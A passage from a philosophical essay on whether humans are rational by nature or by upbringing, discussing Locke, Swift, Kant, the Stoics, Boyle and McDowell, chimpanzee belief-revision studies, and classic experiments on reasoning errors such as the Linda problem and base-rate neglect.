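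The day-labourer remains a difficulty for Locke. If he is close to a "natural", section 60 would make him a ward for life, along with much of the adult population of England. Locke's answer is that the labourer is helpless only with unfamiliar subjects. But a free man must know the law of nature, which is fairly abstract. In section 12 Locke calls it plain to a rational creature who studies it, without saying how much study that takes or when a labourer would find the time.

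### Swift: only capable of reason

On 29 September 1725, while he was finishing *Gulliver's Travels*, the Irish satirist and clergyman Jonathan Swift wrote to the poet Alexander Pope that he had materials for a treatise "proving the falsity of that definition *animal rationale*" and showing that man was only *rationis capax*, capable of reason. He called this the foundation of the whole of his *Travels*. In the same letter he said that he hated "that animal called man" but heartily loved individuals such as John, Peter and Thomas.

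Swift seems never to have written the treatise, so we have to look for its argument in the fourth part of the novel. Gulliver lands in a country where horses, the Houyhnhnms, rule by reason. The literary scholar R. S. Crane noticed that logic textbooks of Swift's student days illustrated definitions by contrasting man, the rational animal, with the horse, the whinnying animal, so Swift had reversed a textbook example. The country is also home to the Yahoos, who have human bodies. According to VoegelinView's *What Makes us Human*, the horses think about the past and the future and deliberate calmly on public affairs, while the Yahoos cannot speak and reason only for short-term gains such as food. When Gulliver describes the wars and lawsuits of Europe, his master among the horses concludes that Europeans have a small share of reason and use it to make their natural vices worse.

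Swift meant the claim to lower expectations. On 26 November he told Pope that he did not hate mankind, but that people like Pope did, because they wanted "reasonable animals" and were angry at being disappointed. Swift said he was no angrier with Robert Walpole, the king's chief minister, than with a kite that had flown off with one of his chickens, though he was pleased when a servant shot it two days later. Gulliver doesn't learn this tolerance. He comes home unable to bear the smell of his family, even though he has been rescued by a kind and patient Portuguese captain, the sort of individual Swift said he loved.

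Unlike Locke, Swift doesn't explain in his letters to Pope how a creature capable of reason becomes rational. He therefore shares only the negative half of the achievement view, that human beings are not rational by nature. VoegelinView finds a hint of the other half in *Gulliver's Travels*. The horses once hunted the Yahoos and killed all but the very young, which would have left no adults to teach the survivors to speak. If this is right, the Yahoos are what human beings become when nobody brings them up. This is conjecture, because Swift never says that Yahoos used to talk, although Gulliver's master does suppose that the first pair came from over the sea and that their descendants grew more savage.

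### Kant: a task for the species

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) drew the distinction in Latin too. Near the end of his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he asks what sets the human species apart. Ideally we would compare ourselves with rational beings from elsewhere, but we don't know any. He says instead that human beings create their own character, because they can perfect themselves according to ends they choose. An animal with the capacity for reason (*animal rationabile*) can thereby make itself a rational animal (*animal rationale*). McLear explains this by distinguishing being rational, which a person may manage at one time and not another, from the capacity for it, which is part of normal human growth.

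In the *Anthropology*, Kant describes how people become rational by developing three natural predispositions. The technical one is for handling things. Kant sees it in the human hand, which nature has fitted for no particular task and so for all of them. The pragmatic one is for living among other people and getting their cooperation. The moral one is for acting freely under laws.

His lectures on teaching fill in the method. A human being is the only creature that needs education, says Kant, in *On Education*. Young swallows, newly hatched and still blind, already take care not to dirty the nest. A child has no such instinct and needs a plan of conduct of its own, and until the child can make one, other people have to do so. Their work has four parts:

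- Discipline restrains the child's unruliness. Kant thinks that children first go to school less to learn anything than to get used to sitting still and doing as they are told, so that as adults they won't act on every passing idea.
- Culture gives skills, such as reading and writing, that serve many purposes.
- Discretion gives the manners and judgement that people need to be liked and to have influence.
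- Moral training forms a disposition to choose only good ends, which Kant defines as ends that everyone must approve and could share.

Kant adds that children can be trained like horses, but that this isn't enough. They must also learn to think, so that they act on principles and not at random. He thinks discipline must come first, because a person can make up for missed lessons later but not for a failure of discipline in childhood.

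Kant also raises a problem that Locke passes over, which is that human beings can be educated only by other human beings, who needed education themselves. He concludes that no single generation can complete this education, and that each must pass on what it has learned to the next. In the *Anthropology* he says that every other animal, left to itself, reaches its full purpose as an individual, whereas among human beings only the species does. When an Archimedes or a Newton dies, a child who is learning the alphabet takes his place. Locke's pupil can become a reasonable creature by the end of his schooling, but Kant sees becoming fully rational as a project for humankind and doubts that anyone alive has completed it.

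Kant admitted that he knew little about what education adds. He said that it imparts some things and merely develops others, and he wished that powerful people would pay for an experiment to find out which. He was less careful about peoples he called savage. He said that they could never get used to European manners, and described their condition as that of an animal that had not yet developed its human nature. Locke had at least said that the native peoples of America were not all born with worse understandings than Europeans. If people have to earn the name "human" or "rational", whoever awards the name can also withhold it, as Kant did here.

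### The Stoics: everyone has reason, almost nobody uses it well

The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC, attributed the development of reason to age, whereas Locke and Kant attributed it to exercise. The ancient compiler Aetius reports the Stoic account, which *Innatism and the Stoa* translates. At birth the leading part of the soul is like a sheet of paper ready for writing, and the senses write on it first. Someone who has seen something white keeps a memory of it, and many similar memories make up experience. Some concepts then form unintentionally, while others come from instruction and attention. The concepts that form unintentionally complete reason, "in virtue of which we are called rational", by the age of seven.

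Other ancient writers give a different age. Iamblichus, a philosopher of the third and fourth centuries AD, says that for the Stoics reason comes together at about fourteen. Diogenes Laertius, who wrote lives of the philosophers, reports a Stoic view that human speech, which expresses thought, matures at fourteen. Perhaps a child has the basic stock of concepts at seven and full command of them at fourteen, though this is only one way to reconcile the reports. On either account, a child doesn't need to go to school or study geometry to become rational.

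The Stoics held, however, that only the wise use reason rightly, and that a wise person is as rare as the phoenix. They considered everyone else a fool. A Stoic would therefore say that the labourer's reason is complete but full of false judgements, whereas Locke says that it is undeveloped. On the Stoic view the labourer has something to unlearn, like Philoponus's misinformed pupil, while on Locke's view the labourer mainly needs practice.

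### Is the dispute only about a word?

Viscount Bolingbroke, a politician and a friend of both men, thought that Swift was quarrelling about words. The new definition "will not bear examination", he wrote in December 1725. He said that once reason is defined, the distinction is no better than one in Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, where the priest Cotta says that the gods at most gave us reason, and that whether it is good or bad reason depends on us. Bolingbroke's objection can be put as a dilemma. If reason is the power to draw conclusions, the fools and rogues in Swift's satire have it, so they are rational animals. If reason means reasoning well, most people often lack it, but those who called man a rational animal never denied that.

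The Jesuit political theorist James V. Schall makes a similar reply in the Kirk Center's *On Essays and Letters*. He says that people who use reason improperly are still using it, and so remain rational animals. This is a good answer to most of Swift's examples. A lawyer who proves that white is black is reasoning with some skill. Locke's party man, who infers that a doctrine is true because good men hold it, is also reasoning, though badly. Swift can still say that people hear "rational animal" as a compliment, and that he wants to take it away from them. Gulliver says at the end of the book that he could put up with human vices if people weren't also proud. But that is an objection to vanity, and the old definition could still be true.

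One way to tell whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed word and see what the parties still disagree about. If we ban the word "rational", Aristotle and Locke agree on much. Both think that a newborn child, unlike a kitten, can come to reason over time, and that most adults reason badly about many things because of how they have lived. Aristotle can say that Locke's labourer has the natural capacity to follow long arguments but hasn't acquired the ability to do it, and Locke believes this too.

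Some of the disagreements are about facts. Locke thinks that people can reason well about some subjects and badly about others, so a man may reason well in the market but not in church. The Stoics think that an untaught adult already has everything that reason consists of, and Locke disagrees. Kant thinks that human capacities take many generations to develop fully, while Aristotle expected some of his own fellow citizens to develop theirs fully.

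### Someone who never reasons

Schall's reply does not cover a person who has never used reason, well or badly. In April 1726, on a visit to London, Swift met a boy called Peter who seemed to be such a person. Peter had been living alone in a German forest, and the king had brought him to court. Swift's friend Dr Arbuthnot took charge of him and tried to teach him, but Peter never learned to say more than a few words. Swift doubted that Peter was wild in the sense the court supposed.

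Suppose Peter was an ordinary child whom nobody had brought up. On Aristotle's theory he is a defective member of a rational kind, like a dog that has gone blind, whereas on the achievement view he is not yet rational. The Roman Stoic Seneca allowed for such cases in a letter that lists animals without reason, animals not yet rational, and animals that are rational but imperfect.

"Defective" implies that Peter lacks something he ought to have. A horse that never reasons doesn't, so anyone who calls Peter defective is judging him by the standard of his kind. "Not yet rational" doesn't by itself imply any loss, but in practice Locke applies the same standard. He complains that bad habits keep reason from the service it "was designed for", and he could say the same of a boy whom nobody taught to speak. As long as the person could have learned, the two views differ little.

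Locke and Aristotle disagree about people who could never have learned to reason. In his *Essay*, Locke considers "changelings", people who have lived for forty years without any sign of reason, and suggests that they are something between a human being and a beast. He could say this because he thought that we draw the boundaries between species ourselves, by deciding which features go with a name. On that theory, there is no fixed human kind in nature, so a changeling cannot be a defective member of it. Aristotle thought that there was such a kind. He failed to apply the idea consistently to slaves, but it allows him to call a person who cannot reason an unlucky human being. Anyone who rejects Locke's conclusion needs either real kinds like Aristotle's or some ground other than reason for counting people as human.

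## Reason as the form of the human mind: Boyle and McDowell

Matthew Boyle (2012), in *Essentially Rational Animals*, argues that reason changes all our principal mental powers, so that human seeing and wanting differ in kind from a horse's. On this view, "rational" describes the way we have our powers and does not name one of them. Aristotle and Locke disagree about when a person counts as rational, but it is easy to read both as treating reason as a separate power, alongside seeing, wanting, remembering and walking.

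Boyle thinks reason is related to human perception and desire roughly as the rules of chess are related to the pieces. The rules are not another piece, and without them the knights and bishops would be only carved wood. Philosophers call Boyle's position the transformative view. If this view is right, there is no complete animal mind for reason to join, at birth or later, so the question whether people are born rational or become so needs rewording.

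### Genus and difference

Boyle takes his argument from the tenth book of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. Aristotle says there that two things can differ in species only if they share a genus, as a horse and a human being share the genus animal. He adds that what they share, the animal, "must also be other for each of them".

Boyle thinks that the human being and the horse are related as red and blue are. Red and blue are both colours, but red is not plain colour with a further ingredient mixed in, and nobody could remove the redness and keep the colour. A black horse and a chestnut horse, by contrast, are the same kind of animal and differ only in their coats. To be an animal is largely to perceive, to want things and to move about in pursuit of them, and reason sets human beings apart within that genus. So, if Aristotle is right about species, reason makes perceiving and wanting in a human being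 different from what they are in a horse.

A critic of Boyle could compare a rational animal to a refrigerated van, which is essentially different in kind from an ordinary van but has an engine that runs the same way. Aristotle may not fully support Boyle. McLear points out that in the *Topics* Aristotle sometimes treats a thing's genus as what it is and its difference as only a quality it has. On that view, rationality could be added to an animal without changing its animal powers.

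Herder defended a version of the transformative view in his *Treatise on the Origin of Language* (1772). He wrote that human beings differ from the animals in kind and not by "levels of more or less". He thought the difference lay in the "unfolding of all forces" in a new direction, so that a human being has no merely animal senses or drives. He did not mind whether people called this difference understanding, reason or awareness, as long as they did not imagine a separate force or a higher level of the forces that animals have. Hegel later said that thinking permeates even human feeling.

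Herder tied all this to language, as Boyle does not. This matters for a child who grows up without any.

### Reason as a supervisor

Boyle's opponents hold what he calls additive theories. These first describe perception and desire without mentioning reason, much as one would describe them in a dog, and then add a separate capacity that monitors what perception and desire produce and sometimes overrules it. The most famous form of this picture is Plato's image of a charioteer with two horses. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward also finds it in recent theories that ground the mind in bodily skill, where reasoning tends to appear as a distinct layer on top of skilled engagement with the environment.

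In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016), Boyle raises two difficulties for additive theories, each modelled on a classic problem for Descartes's view that mind and body are separate things. Thomas Aquinas had made similar objections to the idea that a human being has one soul for perceiving and another for reasoning.

The interaction problem is how reason could make the right kind of use of powers that are independent of it. Suppose Ruth sees smoke coming from the toaster and concludes that the toast is burning. If her perception already presents the smoke to her as a fact she can reason from, then it seems to involve her reason from the start. If it gives her only an inclination to expect something, then she learns something about herself, as she would by noticing her hand twitch, but nothing about the toaster.

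The unity problem is about the word "I". On the additive view, an animal does the wanting and reason oversees it, as a rider oversees a horse. When Ruth is hungry, she says "I'm hungry", but a rider does not say this when the horse is hungry. Defenders of the additive view therefore need to explain what entitles the reasoning Ruth to say "I" rather than "it" of the animal she supervises.

An additive theorist has a fairly good answer to the second problem. "I" refers to the whole organism, so Ruth can say "I weigh sixty kilos" and "I've digested my lunch" although her reason has nothing to do with either. Boyle can reply that hunger is different. Ruth learns her weight from the scales, as anyone else could, but she doesn't find out that she is hungry by noticing that she keeps looking at the fridge. Her hunger is her own point of view on the fridge. This is a strong reply to anyone who pictures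 reason as a rider. It is less clear whether it shows that human hunger differs in kind from a dog's, since the dog's hunger is presumably the dog's point of view too.

### McDowell and second nature

The philosopher John McDowell reaches a similar view in *Mind and World* (1994), starting from the premise that experience must be able to justify our beliefs. He thinks only something that already has the form of a thought can do this. A bare impact on the senses can cause a belief, and so excuse a person for holding it, but it can't give her a reason for it. He concludes that in adult humans the capacities used in judging are already at work in seeing.

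Natural science describes a world of causes, in which nothing is correct or mistaken, so the capacity to respond to reasons can seem to come from outside nature. McDowell answers that this capacity is second nature. He takes the model from Aristotle's ethics, where a well-brought-up person comes to see that a situation calls for courage or generosity as directly as other people see that it is raining. People are not born with this sensitivity but acquire it through upbringing, after which it is part of how they are. McDowell extends the account from ethical reasons to reasons of every sort. Children become responsive to these mainly by learning a language, because in doing so they learn what earlier speakers came to treat as a reason for what.

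McDowell says the result is natural because human beings normally mature in this way. He thinks the puzzle arises only if we assume that nature contains nothing beyond what scientific laws describe. His sense of "nature" is close to Aristotle's, in which a thing's nature is what it is when fully developed, and far from Paley's, which excludes whatever depends on instruction.

Reason can then be essential to human beings and still depend on cultivation. Similarly, a young white-crowned sparrow has to hear adults sing before it can produce the normal song, yet singing is natural to its species. The cultivation McDowell has in mind is mostly ordinary upbringing among people who talk. It does not require geometry, or any schooling, so on his view Locke's day-labourer is as much a rational animal as Locke is. Locke would say that the labourer has gone only a small part of the way towards becoming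 rational, whereas McDowell would say that he has made the whole of the change that matters, though he may still reason poorly.

The account fits infants less well. McDowell says that human beings are born mere animals and turn into thinkers as they grow up. A newborn's sight would then be animal sight, and would have to become another kind of sight as she learns language. Boyle's argument is about the species, and suggests instead that a newborn's sight is human from the start because of the kind of creature she is. In that case reason shapes a baby's perception before she can reason, which is hard to understand except as a claim about what her perception will become.

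The case of a child whom nobody ever talked to shows the difference between the two accounts more clearly. On McDowell's account, the child would be a human being whose mind had remained a mere animal's, though nothing was wrong with the child. On Boyle's, the child would have human powers that had failed to develop, much as Aristotle would have said. If the child and a sister who can talk both snatch their hands back from a fire, McDowell's account implies that they perceived the fire in different ways, and it isn't obvious what that difference explains. Studies of people who learned a first language late are relevant here, since they may show how much those people were thinking beforehand.

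Woodward (2024) avoids the difficulty by giving up the claim about the species. He holds that human beings as such are not rational animals but have the potential to become rational, and that this potential is a morally relevant difference in kind from other animals. He takes being rational to mean responding appropriately to value. Because this standard is evaluative, he and Boyle disagree less than their wording suggests. Boyle can agree that many people respond badly to value, since they are still responding to it.

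### What experiments on error can't show

Mistakes on the Reagan question are not a problem for Boyle or McDowell, because the transformative view uses "rational" in its classifying sense. Someone who ranked the combined event as more likely may have thought that cutting money for local governments sounded like Reagan, which is a poor reason but still a reason. A person who reasons badly all day is still a rational animal, just as someone who loses every game of chess is still playing chess.

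The view that reason is the form of the human mind explains what a reasoning error is and why only some creatures make them, which is a strength as far as it goes. But it doesn't address how well people reason, so it is not evidence that juries or investors reason well.

The transformative view has some content even though no result about reasoning could upset it, because it rules out things that many people believe. It holds that no complete account of human perception can leave reason out, and that a person and an ape who both see a fig in a tree are doing different kinds of thing. But it is hard to say what observation would count against these claims. The philosopher James Conant, who shares the view, grants that an animal's sense organs might be physiologically indistinguishable from ours in countless respects, so comparing eyes and nerves wouldn't settle whether they are true. The remaining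 test is whether the view explains human minds better than its rivals do, and critics have argued on several grounds that it doesn't.

### A strong and a moderate version

According to Conant, anyone who rejects the picture of reason as a top layer must accept that human sensing is utterly distinct from animal sensing. McLear thinks there is a position in between. He distinguishes a strong transformative view, which he calls "essentialist", from a moderate one, which he calls "actualist".

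On both versions, having reason changes when our other powers operate and what they produce, and reason is not simply an addition to an independent stock of animal powers. On the strong version, reason also changes what those powers are, so nobody could say what human sight is without mentioning reason. On the moderate version, a human being and a dog have the same capacity for sight, but it works differently in the human being.

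McLear gives the example of a crystal glass wrapped in bubble wrap. The wrapping changes the conditions under which the glass shatters, so it no longer breaks when someone knocks it, but the glass is as fragile as before. A capacity can therefore show itself quite differently without becoming a different capacity.

McLear finds a real case of this in Kant's account of attention. Kant thought that instinct and acquired inclination fix what an animal attends to, and always direct its attention outward, to things like food, shelter and mates. People, he thought, can attend to things that serve no need of theirs, and to their own thinking, from which they can form new concepts. McLear stresses that this control lies in the attending itself, as a basketball player's control lies in the dribbling, and does not come from a higher power that watches over a lower act of attending.

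McLear's paper mainly argues that Kant did not hold the strong view. Kant describes a single scale of cognition, and animals get part of the way up it. He also describes our animal side as being in conflict with our reason, which would be odd if reason had already transformed it. Finally, he holds that what we see depends on something outside us, whereas an inference depends on our own grasp that the premises support the conclusion, and he denies that one capacity could work in both ways.

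Most of this leaves Boyle free to hold the strong view, since he need not agree with Kant. But the point about conflict applies more widely. A man who is giving up smoking craves a cigarette while judging that he shouldn't have one, and the craving doesn't seem to involve much reason. A defender of the strong view can reply that the craving still makes the cigarette seem worth having, and that the man can argue with the craving, as he couldn't with a toothache. This seems true of many cravings, though perhaps not of the worst.

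The comparison with the glass is weak in one respect, because the glass can come out of its wrapping, but an adult can't set her reason aside to find out how her sight works without it. The moderate version is still more convincing. Boyle's two difficulties arise if reason supervises from outside. If it works within the act of attending, Ruth's reason has no separate animal to oversee, and her seeing can serve her thinking without being a different capacity from a dog's. Aristotle's remark about genus and species doesn't settle the matter either, since a difference in how powers work can be essential to a species even when other species share those powers.

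### Do other animals perceive at all?

A second objection concerns other animals. The abstract of a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, argues that if other animals do not perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, then they do not perceive at all. The talk distinguishes two things that reason might do with perception, which are to gain knowledge from it and to reflect on it, by asking whether the light was good enough to trust what one saw. A dog that watches a ball roll under the sofa seems to know where the ball is, and goes there, although it can't wonder whether its eyes deceived it. On this view, reflection is a further use that people make of perception, and the dog's inability to reflect doesn't make its perception a different kind of thing.

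Boyle answers that human and animal perception are different species of the same genus. "Perceives" therefore applies fully, and in the same sense, to a woman and a dog, just as "coloured" does to a red thing and a blue one.

The answer allows that the dog perceives, but it somewhat weakens the theory. If the common idea of perceiving is enough to explain how the dog gets the ball, it should also explain how Ruth gets the ball when she fetches it without thinking, and the special human kind of perceiving then explains less. If the common idea is not enough to explain what the dog does, the objection still holds. The moderate version does not have this problem.

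### Creeping rationalism

Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of 'Creeping Rationalism'*, asks which powers reason is supposed to have transformed. Some transformative theorists say a capacity is rational if it makes sense to ask "Why?" about at least some of its exercises, meaning to ask for the person's reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe earlier used this question to identify intentional action.

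The problem with this test is that we can ask "Why?" about anything people do on purpose, including walking somewhere or holding their breath. Walking and breathing would therefore count as rational capacities. But transformative theorists also hold that natural science can't completely explain rational capacities, because rational states of mind justify one another and natural science doesn't deal with justification. It would follow that physiology can't fully explain breathing, which physiologists would not expect. Hegarty warns that rationality could extend even further, to processes that go on inside a person.

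A natural reply is to make the test stricter, so that a capacity counts as rational only if "Why?" applies to every exercise of it. That excludes breathing, since people breathe in their sleep. But it also seems to exclude desire, which is one of the powers the theory is about, because a man who wakes up thirsty has no reason for being thirsty. Another reply is that when we ask someone why he is holding his breath, we are asking about his decision, not his lungs. This is sensible, but it separates a bodily capacity that reason does not affect from a power of decision that uses it, which is very nearly the additive view. Hegarty concludes that the initially promising ways of limiting which capacities count as rational are either circular or incompatible with the theory's core commitments.

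### Chimpanzees who change their minds

Boyle attributes thought only to human beings and holds that other animals have only sensation and appetite. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested part of this contrast in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, published in *Science* in October. They asked whether chimpanzees would give up a belief when, and only when, the evidence against it was better than the evidence for it.

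Researchers ran five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. In each, someone hid food in one of several boxes, and the chimpanzee got a clue, chose a box, got another clue and could choose again. Seeing the food was strong evidence, and hearing something rattle was weak evidence. ScienceAlert reports that seeing a few crumbs also counted as weak evidence.

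The first two experiments varied the order of the clues. Some chimpanzees heard a rattle from one box, chose it, and then saw food in the other. Others saw the food first and heard the rattle second. An animal that always followed the latest clue would switch boxes in both cases, and one that always kept its first choice would switch in neither. The chimpanzees switched much more often when the rattle, the weaker clue, came first. A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), reports that 15 animals were tested and that the difference was statistically significant in both experiments (p < .001).

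According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?*, the researchers also varied whether the second clue was new or repeated what the chimpanzee already knew. This check is useful because hearing the same rattle twice is hardly better evidence than hearing it once, but an animal that simply counted clues would treat the repeat as a second piece of evidence.

The fifth experiment is the most interesting for philosophers. The conference abstract describes one with the same design, in which 22 chimpanzees received evidence that the experimenter then discredited. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then took out a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. In a comparison condition the screen was transparent, so the chimpanzee had no reason to doubt what it had seen. In another version, the chimpanzee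 chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter took out either a stone, which would explain the noise, or a leaf, which wouldn't. The chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after the picture and the stone than after the clear screen and the leaf, and the effect was about as large for sounds as for sights.

The picture and the stone each removed the reason for choosing the first box, but neither was evidence that the food was in the other. The chimpanzees evidently still connected their choice in some way with what had supported it, which is more than following the strongest signal. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent evidence explicitly and evaluate it by reflecting on it. Jan Engelmann, one of the team, told Scientific American that it is very hard to explain the behaviour without some notion of reflection.

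It may not be quite so hard. A chimpanzee could keep updating its estimate of how likely each box is to hold the apple. The rattle raises the estimate for one box, and the stone, which could have caused the rattle, lowers it again. The animal would need to understand well what makes noises, but it would be thinking only about boxes and stones, never about its own beliefs. The experiments show that chimpanzees respond to the quality of evidence, including when evidence has been discredited, but they don't yet show that a chimpanzee can consider its reason as a reason. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the work, accepts that it points to some sort of reflection but is agnostic about the content of that reflection, because it is unclear how an animal without language could represent a proposition.

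Earlier studies leave similar room for doubt. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* distinguishes noticing that one doesn't know something from thinking about the grounds for what one already believes, and points out that most experiments on animals had tested only the noticing. In Jones and Call (2024), *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, chimpanzees who had not seen which cup held the food were more willing to swap their choice for a smaller, certain reward. They also changed their choice sensibly when they learned what was in the other cup. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* mentions the view of the philosopher Peter Carruthers and his co-author Williams that apes in such tests monitor feelings, such as uncertainty and effort, rather than their own thoughts.

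The findings about chimpanzees are awkward for the strong transformative view but do not refute it. A defender can say that chimpanzees respond to what are in fact reasons, while people respond to reasons as reasons. But if defenders answer each new finding by raising the standard for rationality, the claim that people differ in kind will start to look true only by definition. The moderate view is easier to defend because it allows chimpanzees and people to share capacities that people can also direct. Hegarty rejects the standard itself in *Practically Rational Animals* (2025), arguing that if animals invent new means to their ends by reasoning, they are probably self-conscious, even if they lack the concepts that followers of Kant require.

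Hanna Schleihauf, the study's first author, suggests that the human difference is social: "We give and ask for reasons." That fits McDowell's account, in which people acquire reasons from one another. An experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues, described in the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, provides some evidence for this. Chimpanzees and children of three and five chose between two boxes that held a larger and a smaller reward, and then saw a partner point to the other box. The children tended to look inside again before making their final choice, and the chimpanzees took no notice. In the 2026 conference abstract, however, chimpanzees changed their minds more often when a rival had evidence and they had none than in the reverse case, though the result was only just significant (p = .043). So a chimpanzee may be able to use the fact that another has seen something it hasn't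 but, unlike a three-year-old, not treat a disagreement as a reason to look again.

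## The psychological case that people are systematically irrational

Until about 1970, many psychologists saw people as "intuitive statisticians" whose everyday judgements roughly follow probability theory. According to Costello and Watts (2017), that view lost support partly because Tversky and Kahneman documented errors like the Reagan ranking.

Some psychologists then went to the opposite extreme. Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida wrote in 1975 that the findings had "bleak implications" for human rationality. The next year, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein suggested that "people lack the correct programs for many important judgmental tasks" (quoted in Samuels and Stich, *Rationality and Psychology*, 2004). They thought our species had never had the chance to evolve a mind that can deal with uncertainty in the abstract.

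It was already well known that people reason badly when they are tired, drunk or angry. Psychologists made the new claim that sober, attentive people also err, because of the rules they ordinarily use to make judgments. The main evidence is that the errors run in one direction. If a hundred people hurry through a long column of figures and nearly all their totals are too high, the method of adding is probably at fault, since haste alone would make some totals too high and others too low.

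In a 1974 article reprinted in Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman and Tversky report that several severe errors persisted even when they paid people for correct answers. Experienced researchers made similar mistakes when they relied on intuition. Samuels and colleagues describe a bleak reading of such results, on which ordinary people make these errors because they lack the underlying competence, rather than through slips like saying "par cark" for "car park".

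### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason published the first "selection task" in 1966. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) describes a version that Wason and P. N. Johnson-Laird gave to university students. Each student saw four cards, each with one half covered. Two cards showed their left half, one with a circle and one without, and the other two showed their right half, also one with a circle and one without. Students had to say which covered halves they needed to see to find out whether every one of these cards with a circle on the left also had one on the right.

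Only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would break the rule. A student therefore has to uncover the card showing a circle on the left, because its right half may be empty, and the card showing an empty right half, because its left half may have a circle. The other two cards can't break the rule, whatever is under the cover. In one group of 128 students, five (about 4 per cent) got this right. Most of the others chose only the card with a circle on the left, or that card and the one with a circle on the right.

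Some students who had asked to see only the first card then uncovered both correct cards and found a circle under each cover. The card with the empty right half therefore broke the rule. Many students agreed that it did, but still insisted that they had needed to see only the first card. Inattention does not easily explain this. Changes in wording and design made little difference as long as the material stayed abstract, although people do much better on some realistic versions.

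### Linda

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

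Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so by the rule from the Reagan case, a person cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Yet 89 per cent of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked the feminist bank teller as more likely. So did 85 per cent of 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

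Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the overlap between the two statements. When they didn't, the experimenters tried to make it more and more obvious.

| What participants did | Participants | Rated or chose the feminist bank teller as more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the more probable of the two statements, with no others listed | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rated each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
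| Rated them again, with "bank teller" changed to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rated each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Training in statistics helped a good deal when the question put the two statements side by side, but not at all when they were in a list of eight.

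Tversky and Kahneman used doctors to test whether people make this kind of error because they misread the question, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. They asked 103 specialists in internal medicine to rank a patient's likely symptoms. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91 per cent ranked the pair of symptoms above the rare symptom alone. They then asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one or one among others. Sixty said one among others, so they had understood the question and still got it wrong.

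Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. They judge how well a statement fits their picture of the person or thing, rather than how probable it is. This shortcut is called the *representativeness* heuristic. Extra detail can never make a statement more probable, but it can improve the fit. For example, a feminist bank teller is more like Linda than a bank teller described without that detail.

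They tested this by asking another group how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class. Eighty-five per cent put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. The average rankings by resemblance and by probability correlated almost perfectly (.98). They also gave 58 students two arguments. One was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, because feminist bank tellers are only some of the bank tellers. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. Sixty-five per cent found the second more convincing.

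### Engineers, lawyers and a medical test

People who judge by resemblance tend to overlook anything that doesn't affect it, such as how common a thing is to begin with, which statisticians call its base rate. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men, Jack, spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

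Suppose a description is R times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer. Bayes' rule, the theorem that says how evidence should change a probability, then gives

odds that he is an engineer = R × (number of engineers ÷ number of lawyers).

The first group's odds should be R × 30/70 and the second group's R × 70/30, so whatever R is, the second group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 49/9, or about 5.44, times the first group's. If the first group gives a man a 50 per cent chance of being an engineer, the second should give him odds of 5.44 to 1, or a probability of 84 per cent. The actual averages were 50 per cent in the first group and 55 per cent in the second.

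In a 1973 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to judge the probability that a man called Dick was an engineer. One group was told that he had been picked at random from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the other that he had been picked from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. He was described as thirty, married, able, well motivated and popular with his colleagues. This description was designed to fit both professions equally well, so the right answers were 30 per cent for the first group and 70 per cent for the second. The median answer in both groups was 50 per cent. When people were told nothing about the man, they correctly answered 30 and 70 per cent, so they knew how to use a base rate but ignored it when given an uninformative description.

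In another experiment, 114 graduate students in psychology read about Tom W., a clever, tidy and unsociable young man, and judged which subject he was probably studying. More than 95 per cent thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education. Other participants estimated that humanities and education together had about three times as many students as computer science. The psychology students also had little faith in the kind of personality test behind the description, and guessed that predictions based on such tests would name the right subject about 23 per cent of the time.

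When a test comes back positive, a doctor has to judge how likely the patient is to have the disease. Samuels and Stich report a 1978 study in which Casscells and colleagues asked staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School to make this judgement about a person whose symptoms they knew nothing about. The disease affected 1 person in 1,000, and the test wrongly came out positive in 5 per cent of healthy people.

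Take 1,000 people. One has the disease, and we can assume that the test detects it. Of the 999 who don't, 5 per cent, or about 50, test positive anyway. So about 51 people test positive and one of them is ill:

P(ill given positive) = (0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 ÷ 0.05095 ≈ 0.02.

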